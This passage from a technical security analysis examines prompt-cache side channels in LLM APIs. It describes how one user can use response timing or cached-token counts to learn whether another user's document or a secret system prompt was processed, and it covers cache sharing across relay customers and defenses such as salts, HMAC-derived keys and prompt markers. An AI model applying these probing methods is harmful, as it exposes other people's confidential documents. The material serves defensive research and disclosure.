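A 30,000-token contract would fall between the two lengths. On OpenAI's small model, the saving might well be too small to notice next to the time the application takes to read a PDF. On Anthropic's, the saving would probably be more than a third of a second, and larger models may take longer to process the same text.

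Song and colleagues ran the closest test of Bob's situation. They built an application that summarized PDF files using DeepSeek's commercial API and sent all its users' requests through one account. The attacker was an ordinary user who could measure only the total response time, which included the application's own processing. The attacker prepared 200 documents of roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens each, and the victim uploaded half of them. The attacker counted any response under two seconds as a hit and reached an average accuracy of 89%, with a false positive rate of 5%.

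These results seem to conflict with those of Gu and colleagues, who could not distinguish hits from misses by speed at DeepSeek in autumn 2024, but that may be because their prompts were only 5,000 tokens long. Song and colleagues also used a very simple application, and a busier one would give a weaker signal. DeepSeek's speeds may have changed since.

Even an accurate test can mislead Bob if he had little reason for suspicion. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that someone else has just uploaded the draft, and that his test detects 89% of hits and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. After a fast response, the chance becomes:

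(0.10 × 0.89) / (0.10 × 0.89 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.66

If he had started at 1%, it would rise to only about 15%. A response time can therefore strengthen a well-founded suspicion, but it is a poor way for Bob to search through many unlikely documents.

When an application shows its users what each request cost or how many tokens came from the cache, one user can tell whether a document was already cached without relying on noisy response times. The document's length hardly matters, provided it is long enough to be cached. Coding tools and developer platforms may show these figures, as may any product that passes the provider's discounts on to its customers. Applications that handle long documents and display answers as the model writes them remain somewhat exposed even if they hide the figures. A chat application with short prompts, no usage figures and answers that arrive all at once reveals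 very little.

A cache hit that is hidden from the token count may still show in the response time. OpenAI recommends giving each customer or user a separate prompt cache key to help prevent probing. But according to OpenAI's guide to diagnosing cache misses, a changed key can make the usage figures report a miss when no physical miss occurred. A user probing the cache would then see zero cached tokens, but the answer might still arrive faster than it would after a real miss.

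## Relays and resellers that put many customers behind one account

A relay sells access to several providers' models through one API and usually forwards its customers' requests under its own provider credentials. The provider then applies its account boundary to the relay as a whole, so the relay's customers can share cached work even if they are unrelated and use different applications.

Suppose the contract-review company buys its inference from a relay. Alice still uses the company's application, but Bob has opened his own relay account. Alice's upload goes through these steps:

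1. The application sends her prompt to the relay with a key that the relay issued to the contract-review company.
2. The relay checks the key and the company's balance. At this point, it can still tell which customer sent the request.
3. The relay picks a provider that offers the requested model, and one of the credentials it holds there.
4. It replaces the company's key with that credential and translates the request into the provider's format.
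5. The provider identifies the relay's account from the credential and looks for cached work in that account.
6. The relay receives the answer and the token counts, charges the company and passes the answer on.

Bob's request arrives with a different key, and the relay bills it to a different customer. But if the relay sends both requests to the provider with the same credential, the provider cannot tell the two customers apart. Sun and colleagues call this key pooling.

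Bob has an advantage he lacked as a user of the application, because he now receives API responses directly. According to OpenRouter's guide to prompt caching, every response includes the number of cached tokens, so he doesn't need to time anything. He can also choose which provider gets his requests. But he now has to reproduce the application's 3,000 tokens of instructions himself.

That is a serious obstacle if the instructions are secret, but not if they belong to a popular coding agent. Of the 17 public agent prompts that Sun and colleagues collected, 15 contain nothing that changes from run to run. In the other two, the first changing detail comes after more than 98% of the text. An attacker can also target the instructions themselves. Someone with a supposed leak of a company's secret prompt could use a cache hit to check that it is genuine.

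OpenRouter, a large relay, reports more than 200 trillion tokens a month and 10 million users, and an outside estimate put its share of the world's language-model tokens at about 2% in May 2026. Many smaller relays run open-source programs. Willison (2026) describes an investigation by Matt Lenhard into resellers, mostly in China, that offer discounts by pooling API keys from sources including free trials and purchases with stolen credit cards. The resellers mostly use One API and a newer offshoot, NewAPI, which are both legitimate programs for spreading requests across a set of credentials.

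### Cache hits between OpenRouter customers

In late 2025, Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found no sharing between accounts. The tests also included requests sent to these providers through OpenRouter. Fahey compared three routes: directly to the provider, through OpenRouter with its default credentials, and through OpenRouter with BYOK, where customers supply their own provider credentials. On each route, the victim and the attacker were either the same customer or two different ones, which made six scenarios per provider, with 250 pairs of requests in each.

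These are the results for two different customers:

| Provider | Direct | OpenRouter by default | OpenRouter with BYOK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No cached tokens | Cached tokens in 100% of the responses that gave a count | No cached tokens |
| Fireworks | No timing difference | Attempted hits 42 ms faster than misses | No timing difference |
| OpenAI | No cached tokens | Cached tokens in 4.8% of responses | No cached tokens |

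The token counts are stronger evidence than the timings. At Groq, attempted hits averaged 365 milliseconds and misses 396, a difference that did not come close to Fahey's threshold of one in 100 million. At OpenAI, attempted hits took longer on average than misses (858 milliseconds compared with 574), but only about one in 20 attempted hits was a real hit, so the gap probably came from noise.

Only the Fireworks result depends on timing. The timing difference easily passed the threshold, with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, and was close to the 49 milliseconds that a single OpenRouter customer saved by repeating its own prompt. With BYOK, the timing test still detected cache hits within one customer's account but not between customers. That makes the Fireworks result fairly convincing, although it covers one model and the study is inconsistent about whether Fireworks returns cached-token counts.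 According to the text it doesn't, but the results list a detection from token counts in one BYOK scenario.

OpenAI's 4.8% is 12 of the 250 probes. Fahey had planned to count token reports as a detection only if more than half of the probes showed cached tokens, so this result fell short of that threshold. It is still evidence of sharing, because the prompts were thousands of random letters and were very unlikely to match by accident. The rate may have been low because OpenRouter spread its requests over several OpenAI accounts, or because OpenAI sent many probes to machines that had not processed the victim's prompt. The test could not show which explanation was right.

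Fahey concludes that OpenRouter's shared credentials cause the leak, but Sun and colleagues point out that BYOK can change the capacity reserved for a request, its scheduling and its route as well as the credential. They repeated the comparison with their four-request test and got cross-customer hits in all five default trials and none of the five BYOK trials. Each BYOK customer could still reuse its own prompt, so caching was working.

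The researchers then called an unnamed provider directly and varied only the credential, assigning trials at random and keeping the prompts and schedule the same. Two simulated customers shared cached work in all five trials with one account and in none of the five with separate accounts. Separate accounts also stopped the sharing through two relay programs, NewAPI and LiteLLM. These results make the shared credential a much more likely cause of the sharing than anything else about OpenRouter's routing.

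### How relay programs choose a credential

Sun and colleagues read the source code of five relay programs and found that, by default, none of them considers the customer's identity when picking a provider credential.

| Program | Default choice of credential |
|---|---|
| NewAPI | At random for each request |
| uni-api | In rotation |
| MetaAPI | At random, with weights |
| LiteLLM | At random |
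| Sub2API | Based on details such as the session and model, or at random if a request has none |

With these defaults, an operator who buys more credentials to keep customers apart can end up spreading each customer's text across more caches. Three of the programs choose a new credential for every request, so a long conversation gradually reaches the cache behind each one.

Suppose a relay has k credentials with separate caches and picks one at random each time. Alice's application sends n requests that all begin with her contract, and Bob sends one probe while the entries are still cached. The chance that the probe goes to a cache containing the contract is:

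1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ

With ten credentials, Bob has a 10% chance if Alice's application sent one request and an 88% chance if it sent 20.

A small experiment supports the idea that the chosen credential decides the outcome. With a pool of two keys, the second customer got a hit in all three trials where the program happened to pick the same key for both customers, and in none of the three where it picked different keys.

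When Sun and colleagues put two customers on one Anthropic credential, all five programs let them share cached work, as they had with an OpenAI credential. The second customer's request reused 1,066 to 1,074 tokens. The researchers found no cross-customer hits with Gemini's automatic caching in any valid test. Four of the programs rejected requests to create an explicit Gemini cache, and LiteLLM allowed them only after the operator granted permission.

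All five programs can tie a customer to one credential, but the operator has to set this up. In NewAPI, for example, the operator creates a group for the customer and gives it a channel with a single key. The credentials must also belong to accounts whose caches the provider keeps separate. In the researchers' first MetaAPI configuration, a broad rule about which models a customer could use bypassed the restriction on routes.

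### How common the sharing is

To see how widespread the problem was on OpenRouter, Sun and colleagues started with the platform's daily rankings of the 50 most-used models from July 26 to August 1, 2026. They selected the 28 chat models whose weights are not public and ran the four-request test on them with one pair of accounts. OpenRouter may serve a listed model through more than one provider, so each test covered a particular route.

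For 12 of the 28 models, one customer's request reused work from the other's on at least one route. One model showed no sharing on the route tested. Another 11 gave inconclusive results, for example because the first customer could not get a hit on its own prompt, and four were not tested. The 12 models that showed sharing accounted for 33.7% of the tokens processed by the 28 models and 7.1% of all tokens on OpenRouter.

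The 33.7% measures how popular the affected models are. It does not mean that a third of requests shared a cache, because the rankings don't show how many requests used BYOK or which provider handled them. The researchers used only one pair of accounts, so a result could also depend on which credentials OpenRouter picked. They compared default credentials with BYOK on only one route, so they did not confirm the cause for every model. Still, sharing clearly occurred on several heavily used models, and the retained tests cost only 66 cents for 156 requests.

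The researchers also found and tested four suitable commercial relays that run the open-source programs, two based on NewAPI and two on Sub2API. Three of the four showed sharing, although on the default routes of the Sub2API services it appeared in only two of nine and one of eight valid tests. Such low rates are expected from a relay that spreads requests over a pool of credentials. A customer who ran a single test and got a miss could easily conclude that the service was safe.

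Two more services, whose software the researchers could not identify, shared cached work in both directions. The researchers found no suitable services running uni-api, MetaAPI or LiteLLM, so their evidence on those programs comes only from copies they configured themselves.

### Where an identity gets lost

A relay can separate its customers at one step and still mix them at the next. This can happen in the adapter, the part of a relay program that translates requests into a particular provider's format. In the researchers' test of two Sub2API adapters, both customers sent the same prompt cache key. The general OpenAI adapter forwarded that key, and the second customer reused 185 cached tokens. The Grok adapter instead created a label from each customer's relay key, and the second customer got a cache miss.

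An adapter can also discard a label meant to keep customers separate. In a test with a simulated provider, two customers sent different cache keys through LiteLLM's chat interface. LiteLLM dropped both keys before forwarding the requests, so the customers still shared cached work. The other four programs kept the customers separate in the same test.

Such a fault is hard to notice because requests still succeed. A related LiteLLM problem was noticed in July 2026 only because it was expensive. According to LiteLLM, two releases moved system messages to another part of the prompt when Claude Code ran through one of Amazon Bedrock's interfaces. Customers' cache hit rates fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and their daily spending doubled or tripled, while the answers remained correct. Losing a customer's label would instead increase cache hits and lower bills, so customers would have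 little reason to complain.

Retries are another weak point. When a request fails, NewAPI can retry it with lower-priority credentials. An operator who separates two customers by giving their credentials different priorities may therefore mix them during an outage, and tests under normal conditions would not reveal the problem.

Preventing this means letting some requests fail. Sun and colleagues set up each of the five programs with one credential per customer and no shared fallback, then made Bob's simulated credential return errors. None of the programs sent his requests through Alice's credential. Her requests kept working and getting cache hits, but Bob had no service until his credential recovered.

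A relay may also buy from another relay. If the first attaches a separate label to each customer, the second may replace all of those labels with its own. Sun and colleagues tested such a chain with a real provider. Two customers shared cached work when the second relay overwrote their labels or when they had no labels, but not when the second relay preserved the labels. The researchers ran only one trial of each arrangement with the real provider. They then replayed each arrangement with five new prompts and a simulated provider, and confirmed that the relays forwarded the labels as expected.

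Customers usually can't see how many relays are in such a chain, but cache hits can help reveal them. If text sent through one reseller is in the cache for another, the two probably share an account somewhere. Sun and Xiao cite a study that uses this type of signal, *Uncovering and Understanding Hidden Dependencies in the LLM API Reseller Ecosystem* (Ji and colleagues, 2026).

### More customers than separate caches

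A relay could avoid these problems by giving each customer a separate account at the provider, but the supply of accounts is limited. Sun and colleagues note that if a relay has more customers (N) than separate caches from the provider (D), at least two customers must share a cache.

A relay with one OpenAI organization has only one cache domain per processing region, and it has to ask OpenAI for any additional organization. On Anthropic's own API, a relay can have one domain per workspace. Sun and colleagues used a cap of 100 workspaces per organization, based on Anthropic's documentation in August, so a relay with more than 100 customers could not give each one its own domain. The default limit is now 1,000, so the same problem arises above 1,000 customers.

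If the relay divides its customers evenly, the chance that Bob shares a domain with any one other customer is:

(N/D − 1) / (N − 1)

For a relay with 10,000 customers, this gives:

| Separate caches | Customers in each | Chance that two given customers share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (one OpenAI organization in one region) | 10,000 | 100% |
| 100 (Anthropic's limit in the August analysis) | 100 | 0.99% |
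| 1,000 (Anthropic's current default) | 10 | 0.09% |

Even an incomplete division protects most pairs of customers from each other, but an attacker could get around it by opening more relay accounts. If the relay assigned new accounts to 100 domains at random, an attacker with 100 accounts would have a 63% chance of sharing a domain with Alice's application.

A hit within a smaller group also narrows down who sent the text, so Sun and colleagues advise operators to treat such a leak as more serious.

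Some customers must therefore share a domain, but they can learn something from it only if a prompt matches, the cache entry has not expired and the hit leaves a visible sign. The limits are business decisions, and a provider could raise them. A large relay might negotiate for more organizations, but one with millions of users would need far more than any provider currently offers as standard.

Relays that resell consumer subscriptions have even fewer ways to isolate their customers from one another. Sub2API is designed to distribute the quotas of such subscriptions, which may violate providers' terms, according to its documentation. The subscription credentials give no access to workspaces or projects, so each subscription provides one isolation domain, which the relay operator has no setting to divide.

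BYOK avoids the limit because each customer brings a provider account, so the number of domains grows with the number of customers. Neither Fahey nor Sun and colleagues found any sharing between BYOK customers with separate accounts. But customers lose some of the convenience and pricing that attract them to a relay. Two customers whose credentials belong to the same OpenAI organization could still share a cache. The relay must not switch to its own credentials when a customer's credential fails, or an outage could put the customer back in the shared pool.

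BYOK also doesn't separate end users within one customer's account. If the contract-review company uses its own Anthropic workspace through a relay, other users of the relay can no longer test whether Alice's contract is in the cache. But if Bob returns to the company's application, he and Alice share a cache again.

A provider that enforced a separate cache namespace for each customer would remove the limit without requiring more accounts. At the unnamed provider in the earlier credential test, giving two customers different namespace values under one account also stopped the sharing in all five trials, but the provider does not document the namespace field as a security control. Sun and colleagues found that none of the providers they measured offered API customers an enforced namespace, although Fireworks documents isolation keys for separating requests within a deployment. The counting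 argument therefore applies to relays that can separate customers only by giving them different accounts.

### Responses from OpenRouter and other relays

Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter on November 14, 2025, and sent a draft of the paper four weeks later. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code, but did not respond after Fahey sent an invitation. Sun and colleagues measured sharing in summer 2026, so the problem remained on at least some routes.

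OpenRouter's public guidance on caching has focused on savings and data retention. Its caching guide, as of June 2026, describes sticky routing, which tries to send later requests in a conversation to the same provider. OpenRouter tracks this separately for each account, model and conversation, but the tracking only affects which provider gets the request and doesn't isolate caches. Two customers can have separate routing records and still reach the same provider through the same account.

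*Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?* (Clark, 2025) explains OpenRouter's position on "zero data retention", an option that limits requests to services that do not keep customers' data. Clark argues that automatic prompt caching is compatible with this option because the provider stores temporary key-value states, not the text. Google takes the opposite view of caching in its own Gemini models.

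Whichever view is right, zero data retention doesn't prevent cache hits between customers. A company could choose it for its confidential contracts and still send them through a shared cache. OpenRouter publishes a list of services that cache automatically, so customers can avoid them, but customers who do so lose the savings from reusing their own prompts.

In November 2026, OpenRouter took stronger action on a different problem, after security researchers reported that some inference providers had suffered data compromises or appeared to be breaking their own data policies. OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list. It also notified customers who might have been affected. These measures address how providers handle the data they receive, and would not stop one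 OpenRouter customer from getting a cache hit on another's prompt.

The July fix to LiteLLM, an open-source project, restored the cache hits its customers had lost but did not address cache sharing between customers. Sun and colleagues withheld the names of the other commercial relays because they were still disclosing their findings to those relays. Until a relay documents how it separates customers at the provider, a customer who needs that separation can use BYOK with its own account or buy from the provider directly.

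## Cache salts and per-user keys

Few applications can give every end user a separate provider account. An application can instead use one account and attach an identifier to each request so the provider can tell users apart. But providers use these identifiers for different purposes, and sending one does not necessarily keep users' cached work separate.

### Four uses of an identifier

A provider can treat an identifier as any of the following:

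- an abuse label, for tracing a breach of the provider's rules to one end user
- a routing hint, which influences which machine gets a request
- a cache namespace, which limits reuse to requests that carry the same value
- a guaranteed namespace, which the provider also documents as a security boundary

In a test, routing hints can look like namespaces. If two hints send Alice's and Bob's requests to different machines, Bob gets a cache miss. But if his request later goes to Alice's machine, perhaps because another one is overloaded, it can match her cached entries.

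Fireworks lets applications control both routing and cache isolation. Each replica, or running copy of a model, has its own cache, and an application can put a user or session identifier in the `user` field or a session header to steer related requests to one replica. The isolation key becomes part of the cache key, and Fireworks says that requests with different isolation keys will not share cached work. If the contract application varied only the `user` field, Alice and Bob could still end up on the same replica and share its cache.

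W&B Inference, a model-hosting service from Weights & Biases, has a `cache_salt` field. Requests can reuse cached work only if both the start of the prompt and the salt match. Without a salt, identical prompts may share cached work on common infrastructure, and W&B mentions no account boundary that would limit this sharing.

Both companies promise something close to a guaranteed namespace, but neither knows which end user is entitled to which value. Anyone who can set the field can enter a namespace by supplying its value, so the application has to control the field.

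| Field | Use | Effect of giving Alice and Bob different values |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety identifier | Abuse label | No documented effect on the cache |
| OpenAI's older `user` field | Abuse label and routing hint | Their requests may go to different machines |
| OpenAI's prompt cache key, before GPT-5.6 | Mainly a routing hint | Their requests may go to different machines |
| OpenAI's prompt cache key, GPT-5.6 and later | Namespace for usage figures and billing | Separate token counts, but possibly shared computation |
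| Fireworks' `user` field or session header | Routing hint | Their requests may go to different replicas |
| Fireworks' isolation key | Namespace with documented isolation | No shared cached work |
| W&B's `cache_salt` | Namespace with documented isolation | No shared cached work |
| Salts in vLLM and SGLang | Namespace | No shared cached work, if the operator applies them to every request |

### How a salt separates identical prompts

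Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, gives vLLM's default block size as 16 tokens. vLLM puts the salt into the hash of the first block, and every later hash includes the one before it:

hash of block 1 = H(salt, tokens 1 to 16)

hash of block 2 = H(hash of block 1, tokens 17 to 32)

hash of block j = H(hash of block j − 1, tokens in block j)

Suppose the contract application runs on a vLLM server, and Alice and Bob upload the same draft. Their prompts share their first 33,000 tokens, which fill 2,062 blocks and half of another. Without salts, all 2,062 hashes match, and Bob's request reuses 32,992 tokens.

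Now suppose the application sends one salt for Alice's firm and another for Bob's. The first block has the same tokens in both prompts but a different hash. Each block's hash depends on the hash of the block before it, so all the later hashes differ too. The engine finds none of Bob's blocks in the cache and has to process his whole prompt. It then stores his blocks under his firm's salt, so his next question about the contract gets a cache hit.

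This removes both signs of Alice's upload. Bob's request shows no cached tokens and takes as long as any new prompt of that length would under the same load.

The separation relies on different inputs producing different hashes. Since version 0.11, vLLM has used SHA-256 by default, which makes an accidental match practically impossible. Operators can choose a faster, non-cryptographic hash, but vLLM warns that collisions could then leak private information between tenants.

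Salted blocks still share one pool of memory. When the pool runs short, vLLM discards the least recently used blocks, whatever their salt. A burst of uploads from Alice's firm could therefore push Bob's contract out of the cache. Bob might notice that the server was busy, but he could not test for a particular document this way.

A salt can cover any group whose members are allowed to learn about one another's requests. With one salt per law firm, requests from Alice's colleagues can reuse the computation cached for her contract. A firm that doesn't allow some of its teams to learn about one another's requests would need a salt for each team.

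SGLang stores cached prompts as a tree. According to Addagada, a salt gives each user a separate root and therefore a separate tree. Sun and colleagues report that both vLLM and SGLang already support this separation, so a service that runs either engine mainly has to send the right value with every request.

### What OpenAI's prompt cache key separates

OpenAI's `user` field once helped the company trace abuse and, according to OpenAI's undated forum thread *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter*, also influenced routing. OpenAI chose a machine by organization and by a hash of roughly the first 256 tokens of the prompt, and the `user` value could improve how requests were grouped.

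These purposes could conflict. One developer in the thread pointed out that an application that sent a different value for each person to help track abuse might scatter requests that shared the same instructions and lose the caching discount. OpenAI then split the field into a prompt cache key for routing and a safety identifier for tracking abuse.

OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier* lets developers use a session ID as the safety identifier for visitors who have not logged in. Since June 2026, a dashboard has shown developers which safety identifiers had requests blocked, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. An application that sends only the safety identifier distinguishes its users for safety purposes, but it has no documented reason to expect a separate cache for each user.

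On models before GPT-5.6, the prompt cache key mainly helps requests with the same beginning reach the same machine. OpenAI recommends using a stable key for such requests and dividing busy traffic among several keys so that each handles about 15 requests per minute. For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, and later models, OpenAI handles routing automatically, and routing is no longer the key's main purpose. As of November 2026, OpenAI recommends separate keys for customers or users who need separate "cache accounting", and says that this also helps prevent cache-hit probing.

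That could mean separate reporting, separate reuse or separate timing, and OpenAI's documentation supports these to different degrees.

The evidence for separation between customers is clearest in reporting. OpenAI says it keeps separate accounting for customers with different keys, even if their prompts begin identically. If Bob uploads Alice's draft with his own key, the reported token count should not reveal that she uploaded it too.

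It is less certain that changing the key prevents reuse. OpenAI's caching guide says the key separates cache reuse between groups of requests, but OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* says a miss reported after a key change may not be a physical miss. The server may therefore still have reused Alice's states.

Response times are not guaranteed, so a request billed as a cache miss may still be fast. Similarly, OpenAI's minimum cache lifetime determines whether tokens qualify for the lower price, but it does not guarantee that a request reuses stored states or runs faster.

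The key is still worth using because it should hide the token counts, the more revealing of the two signs, even in an application that shows its users what each request cost. But the company may pay the write price for Bob's 30,000 contract tokens even when the server has skipped most of the work.

The change in purpose can cause a problem for older applications. A developer who followed the earlier advice may have used one key for all requests with the same instructions. If the application moves to GPT-5.6 and keeps that key, Alice and Bob will be in the same accounting group.

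Fields with the same name can do different things at different companies. The French provider Mistral also has a `prompt_cache_key`, but Mistral's *Prompt caching* describes it as a way to increase the chance of a cache hit, so developers shouldn't assume that it keeps users apart.

### Why the server has to choose the key

A salt gives little protection if Bob can choose it. Suppose the application's web page sends a firm ID with each upload, and the server copies that ID into the salt. Bob can edit the request, enter the ID of Alice's firm and probe her cache.

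The server must take the user's identity from the login and replace any value that the user's browser sends. In Sun and colleagues' tests with a simulated provider, different keys prevented cache sharing between two customers on four of the five relay programs. But on each of those four, one customer could restore the sharing by sending the other's key.

For relays, the researchers recommend deriving the key with an HMAC, a hash that also depends on a secret. Only someone who has the secret can compute the result:

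cache key = first 128 bits of HMAC(secret; customer, model, provider or deployment, policy version)

The customer identity separates Alice from Bob. Including the model and deployment prevents reuse between systems that may handle text or caches differently. The policy version lets the operator replace keys in an orderly way. The relay also encodes the length of each part, so customer "ab" with model "c" cannot produce the same input as customer "a" with model "bc".

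At 128 bits, accidental matches are not a practical concern. For N customers with w valid versions of their keys each, the chance that any two keys collide is at most:

(wN)² / 2¹²⁹

With a million customers and two versions each, that is about 6 × 10⁻²⁷.

If the contract application always sets the key, a plain customer number would separate Alice from Bob as well as an HMAC would. OpenAI's examples look like `support:customer_123`. An HMAC helps when someone can bypass the application, such as a tester with access to the company's API key. The tester could guess a customer number or compute an ordinary hash of Alice's email address, but could not derive her HMAC without the secret. Using an HMAC also avoids giving the provider a customer's name.

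### Tests of derived keys and namespaces

Sun and colleagues tried this on a real OpenAI model, with two customers sharing one account through the relay program NewAPI. They ran the four-request test three times under each of three arrangements:

| Source of the prompt cache key | Second customer got a hit on the first customer's text | First customer got a hit on its own text |
|---|---|---|
| Same key for both customers | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
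| Second customer copied the first customer's key | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Relay derived a key for each customer and ignored theirs | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The result fits the design, but zero hits in three trials, taken alone, would also be compatible with a true sharing rate of up to 71%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The researchers also relied on reported token counts, so the test can't show whether the key separated the computation or only the accounting.

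The randomized test at an unnamed provider, which the researchers call Provider A, gave somewhat stronger evidence. Customers with the same account and namespace value shared cached work in all five trials, and changing either one stopped the sharing in all five. Each comparison has a p-value of 0.008, the smallest possible with five trials on each side. The separate accounts used the same namespace value, so copying another account's value did not give access to its cached work. But Provider A does not document the field as access control, so it could change how the field works without breaking a promise.

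Addagada proposes a similar design, called KVGov, for companies that run their own inference engines. The server derives a salt from a secret and the authenticated user's ID, then includes the salt in the first block's hash. This adds about 1.3 microseconds per request, while Addagada's test server took 32.8 milliseconds to produce the first token for a cached prompt.

In 1,000 simulated trials, KVGov reduced the success rate of three published attacks from 100% to zero. Addagada's simulation assumed that the attacker could always recognize a cache hit and that salted keys never matched. Both figures follow from those assumptions, so they add little to the argument from the hash itself. The hardware tests measured only the leak and did not test the defense. In those tests, a 2,119-token prefix took 149.6 milliseconds uncached.

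The simulation is more useful for comparing weaker defenses. Two of the attacks still succeeded in 19.5% and 9.8% of trials when the cache was cleared after each session, because the attacker could probe during the session. Adding random delays reduced one timing attack's success rate to below 1%, but had no effect on an attack that Addagada modeled as detecting cached text directly. A salt works against both because the attacker's request no longer matches the other user's cache entry.

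### Anthropic, Google and markers in the prompt

In their August review of the documentation, Sun and colleagues found no per-request key comparable to a salt at Anthropic or Google. An application with a moderate number of business customers can instead create a workspace or project for each. If it uses Gemini's explicit caches to separate users, its server must choose which cache each request names, and Google charges for as long as the caches are stored.

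A more widely available option is to put a marker in the prompt itself. NVIDIA recommends the following order:

1. the application's standing instructions
2. a unique identifier for the user or session
3. retrieved documents and other context
4. the user's own text

If Alice's and Bob's markers differ, their prompts stop matching at the marker, even if the contracts that follow are identical. The model processes different text for each user, so the stored states differ too. This separates the computation as well as the token counts, and it works with any cache that requires an exact match from the beginning of the prompt.

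According to NVIDIA, the marker doesn't have to be secret, but it should be anonymous, hard to guess and changed periodically. Knowing Alice's marker would help someone who can write the whole prompt, such as the tester with the API key, but it would not help Bob inside the application, because the server inserts his own marker before anything he writes. Changing a marker cuts its user off from earlier cache entries, so the application should avoid changing it in the middle of a conversation.

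The drawback is that the model reads the marker. Sun and colleagues found that a marker with 96 to 128 random bits typically took 17 to 24 tokens. On 100 local test tasks, the number completed correctly fell from 100 to 79 with one kind of marker and to 85 with another. A pilot of 48 requests to a commercial model found no harm from the marker, but it was too small to rule out occasional errors. The researchers therefore consider markers a fallback for services that offer no suitable field outside the prompt. Developers who use markers should test their application's own tasks with and without them.

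The marker's position also affects what users can share. If it comes before the standing instructions, users can't share even those. On OpenAI's models from GPT-6.2 onward, a marker in the Responses API's top-level `instructions` field would come too late, because OpenAI places that field's contents after the rest of the input. The marker would follow Alice's contract and so would not separate it from Bob's copy. It should go in a message before the contract instead.

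### What separate keys cost

Suppose an application begins every prompt with the same instructions, and each of its 200 customers sends five requests before the cache entries expire. For most models from GPT-5.6 onward, with the default cache lifetime, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write the instructions to the cache and 0.1 times to read them.

Costs in the table are multiples of the normal price for processing the instructions once, assuming that every request after the first in each cache gets a hit.

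| Arrangement | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One cache for all customers | 1.25 + 999 × 0.1 | 101.15 |
| Separate key for each customer | 200 × (1.25 + 4 × 0.1) | 330 |
| No caching | 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 |

Separate keys for each customer cost about 3.3 times as much as one shared cache, but a third as much as no caching. Each additional customer adds 1.15 units because their first request writes to the cache instead of reading from it. Caching therefore saves money only for customers who send more than one request. One request costs 1.25 units with caching and 1 without, while two cost 1.35 with caching and 2 without.

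On some newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges for cache reads at only 0.05 times the normal price. At that rate, the shared cache would cost 51.2 units and separate keys would cost 290. Both totals are lower than before, but separate keys cost more relative to the shared cache.

These figures cover only the shared instructions. In the contract application, the instructions are 3,000 tokens long and each contract is 30,000. If each customer asks five questions about a different contract, the company writes every contract to the cache once and reads it four times, with or without separate keys. Including the contracts and 20-token questions, separate keys raise the total input cost by about 7%. The increase would be much larger for an application with long instructions and short private messages.

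Sun and colleagues modeled that situation. They took 5,713 requests from 3,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and placed them after the instructions of five publicly available coding agents. The instructions were 1,553 to 8,523 tokens long. At the same relative prices as in the example above, giving each customer a completely separate cache cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as sharing everything.

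Separate caches can also reduce how much work an application can send. The researchers note that Anthropic does not count cache reads toward its input rate limit, so replacing reads with writes uses more of the allowance. OpenAI counts cached tokens toward its limit anyway.

### Salting only the private part

Most of this overhead comes from caching text separately for each user when it is the same for everyone. Bob learns nothing about Alice from a cache hit on the application's standing instructions, because every user's prompt contains them. The application could share the cached states for the instructions and add the salt where the private text begins.

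In a block cache, the first private block would use this hash:

hash of first private block = H(salt, hash of last public block, tokens in this block)

The hashes of later blocks include that hash, so the salt separates the rest of the prompt too. Alice and Bob could share the instructions while each keeping a private copy of the contract.

The split has to fall on a block boundary. The contract application's 3,000 tokens of instructions fill 187 blocks of 16 tokens, with eight tokens left over. The next block contains those eight tokens and the first eight of the contract, so it has to be salted. Bob's request would then reuse 2,992 tokens whether or not Alice had uploaded the same draft. If the salt began one block later, Bob could learn from a hit on the mixed block that someone's contract started with the same eight tokens as his.

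In Sun and colleagues' model, sharing only the public part cost 1.7% to 2.5% more than sharing everything, and no customer could reuse another's private tokens. The model counted cached tokens in steps of 128, so the researchers also had to align the public-private split with those larger steps. The figures exclude the cost of refusing requests whose sender the system can't identify.

Addagada estimates that with 2,000 public tokens followed by 119 private ones, a server that shares only the public part would process eight blocks for a new user instead of 133. The first token would take about 41 milliseconds, which preserves 93% of the time saved by full sharing. With 1,500 public tokens, the split would preserve 63%. Addagada calculated these results from measurements of ordinary caching and did not build the split. vLLM's current salt always starts at the first block, so the engine would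 need another setting to control where the salt starts.

An application can get a similar effect now by putting a marker between the instructions and the private text. On OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onward, it also needs a cache breakpoint at the end of the instructions. Without one, OpenAI by default caches only the longer prompt that includes the private text, so other users' requests can't reuse just the instructions.

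The application also has to identify correctly which text is public. Sun and colleagues recommend sharing only fixed templates that the operator has checked and registered, and treating everything else as private by default, including retrieved documents, tool results, stored memories and instructions written for a particular user. If the contract company's software adds a law firm's negotiating position to the company's standing instructions, that passage still belongs after the split.

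## The session and the single request as the boundary

A separate cache key for each end user stops Bob from checking the cache for Alice's contract, but all of Alice's requests still share cached work. This sharing is harmless while Alice writes every request and only she reads the answers. It can become a problem once software agents act for her, because one agent may handle material that should be kept from another.

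In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao take the strictest position, that a request should reveal nothing about any other unless someone has deliberately put the two in the same group.

### Should permission to send requests reveal other requests?

The argument for this boundary starts from least privilege, the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out this principle and also distinguishes permission to read from permission to write. Under least privilege, an API key should let its holder send requests but not learn what others have sent with the same key.

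Providers don't apply the principle that strictly. According to Anthropic, a request to the Claude API can reach the files, batches and skills in its workspace. OpenAI's *List Chat Completions* documents a call that returns stored conversations, but only those the developer chose to store. By contrast, OpenAI caches long prompts by default.

Agents make the principle more important because they send requests that nobody reviews. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two hours of traffic from two large clusters that serve a commercial coding agent on Bailian, Alibaba's model platform. Agents triggered most of the requests, usually after a tool returned a result.

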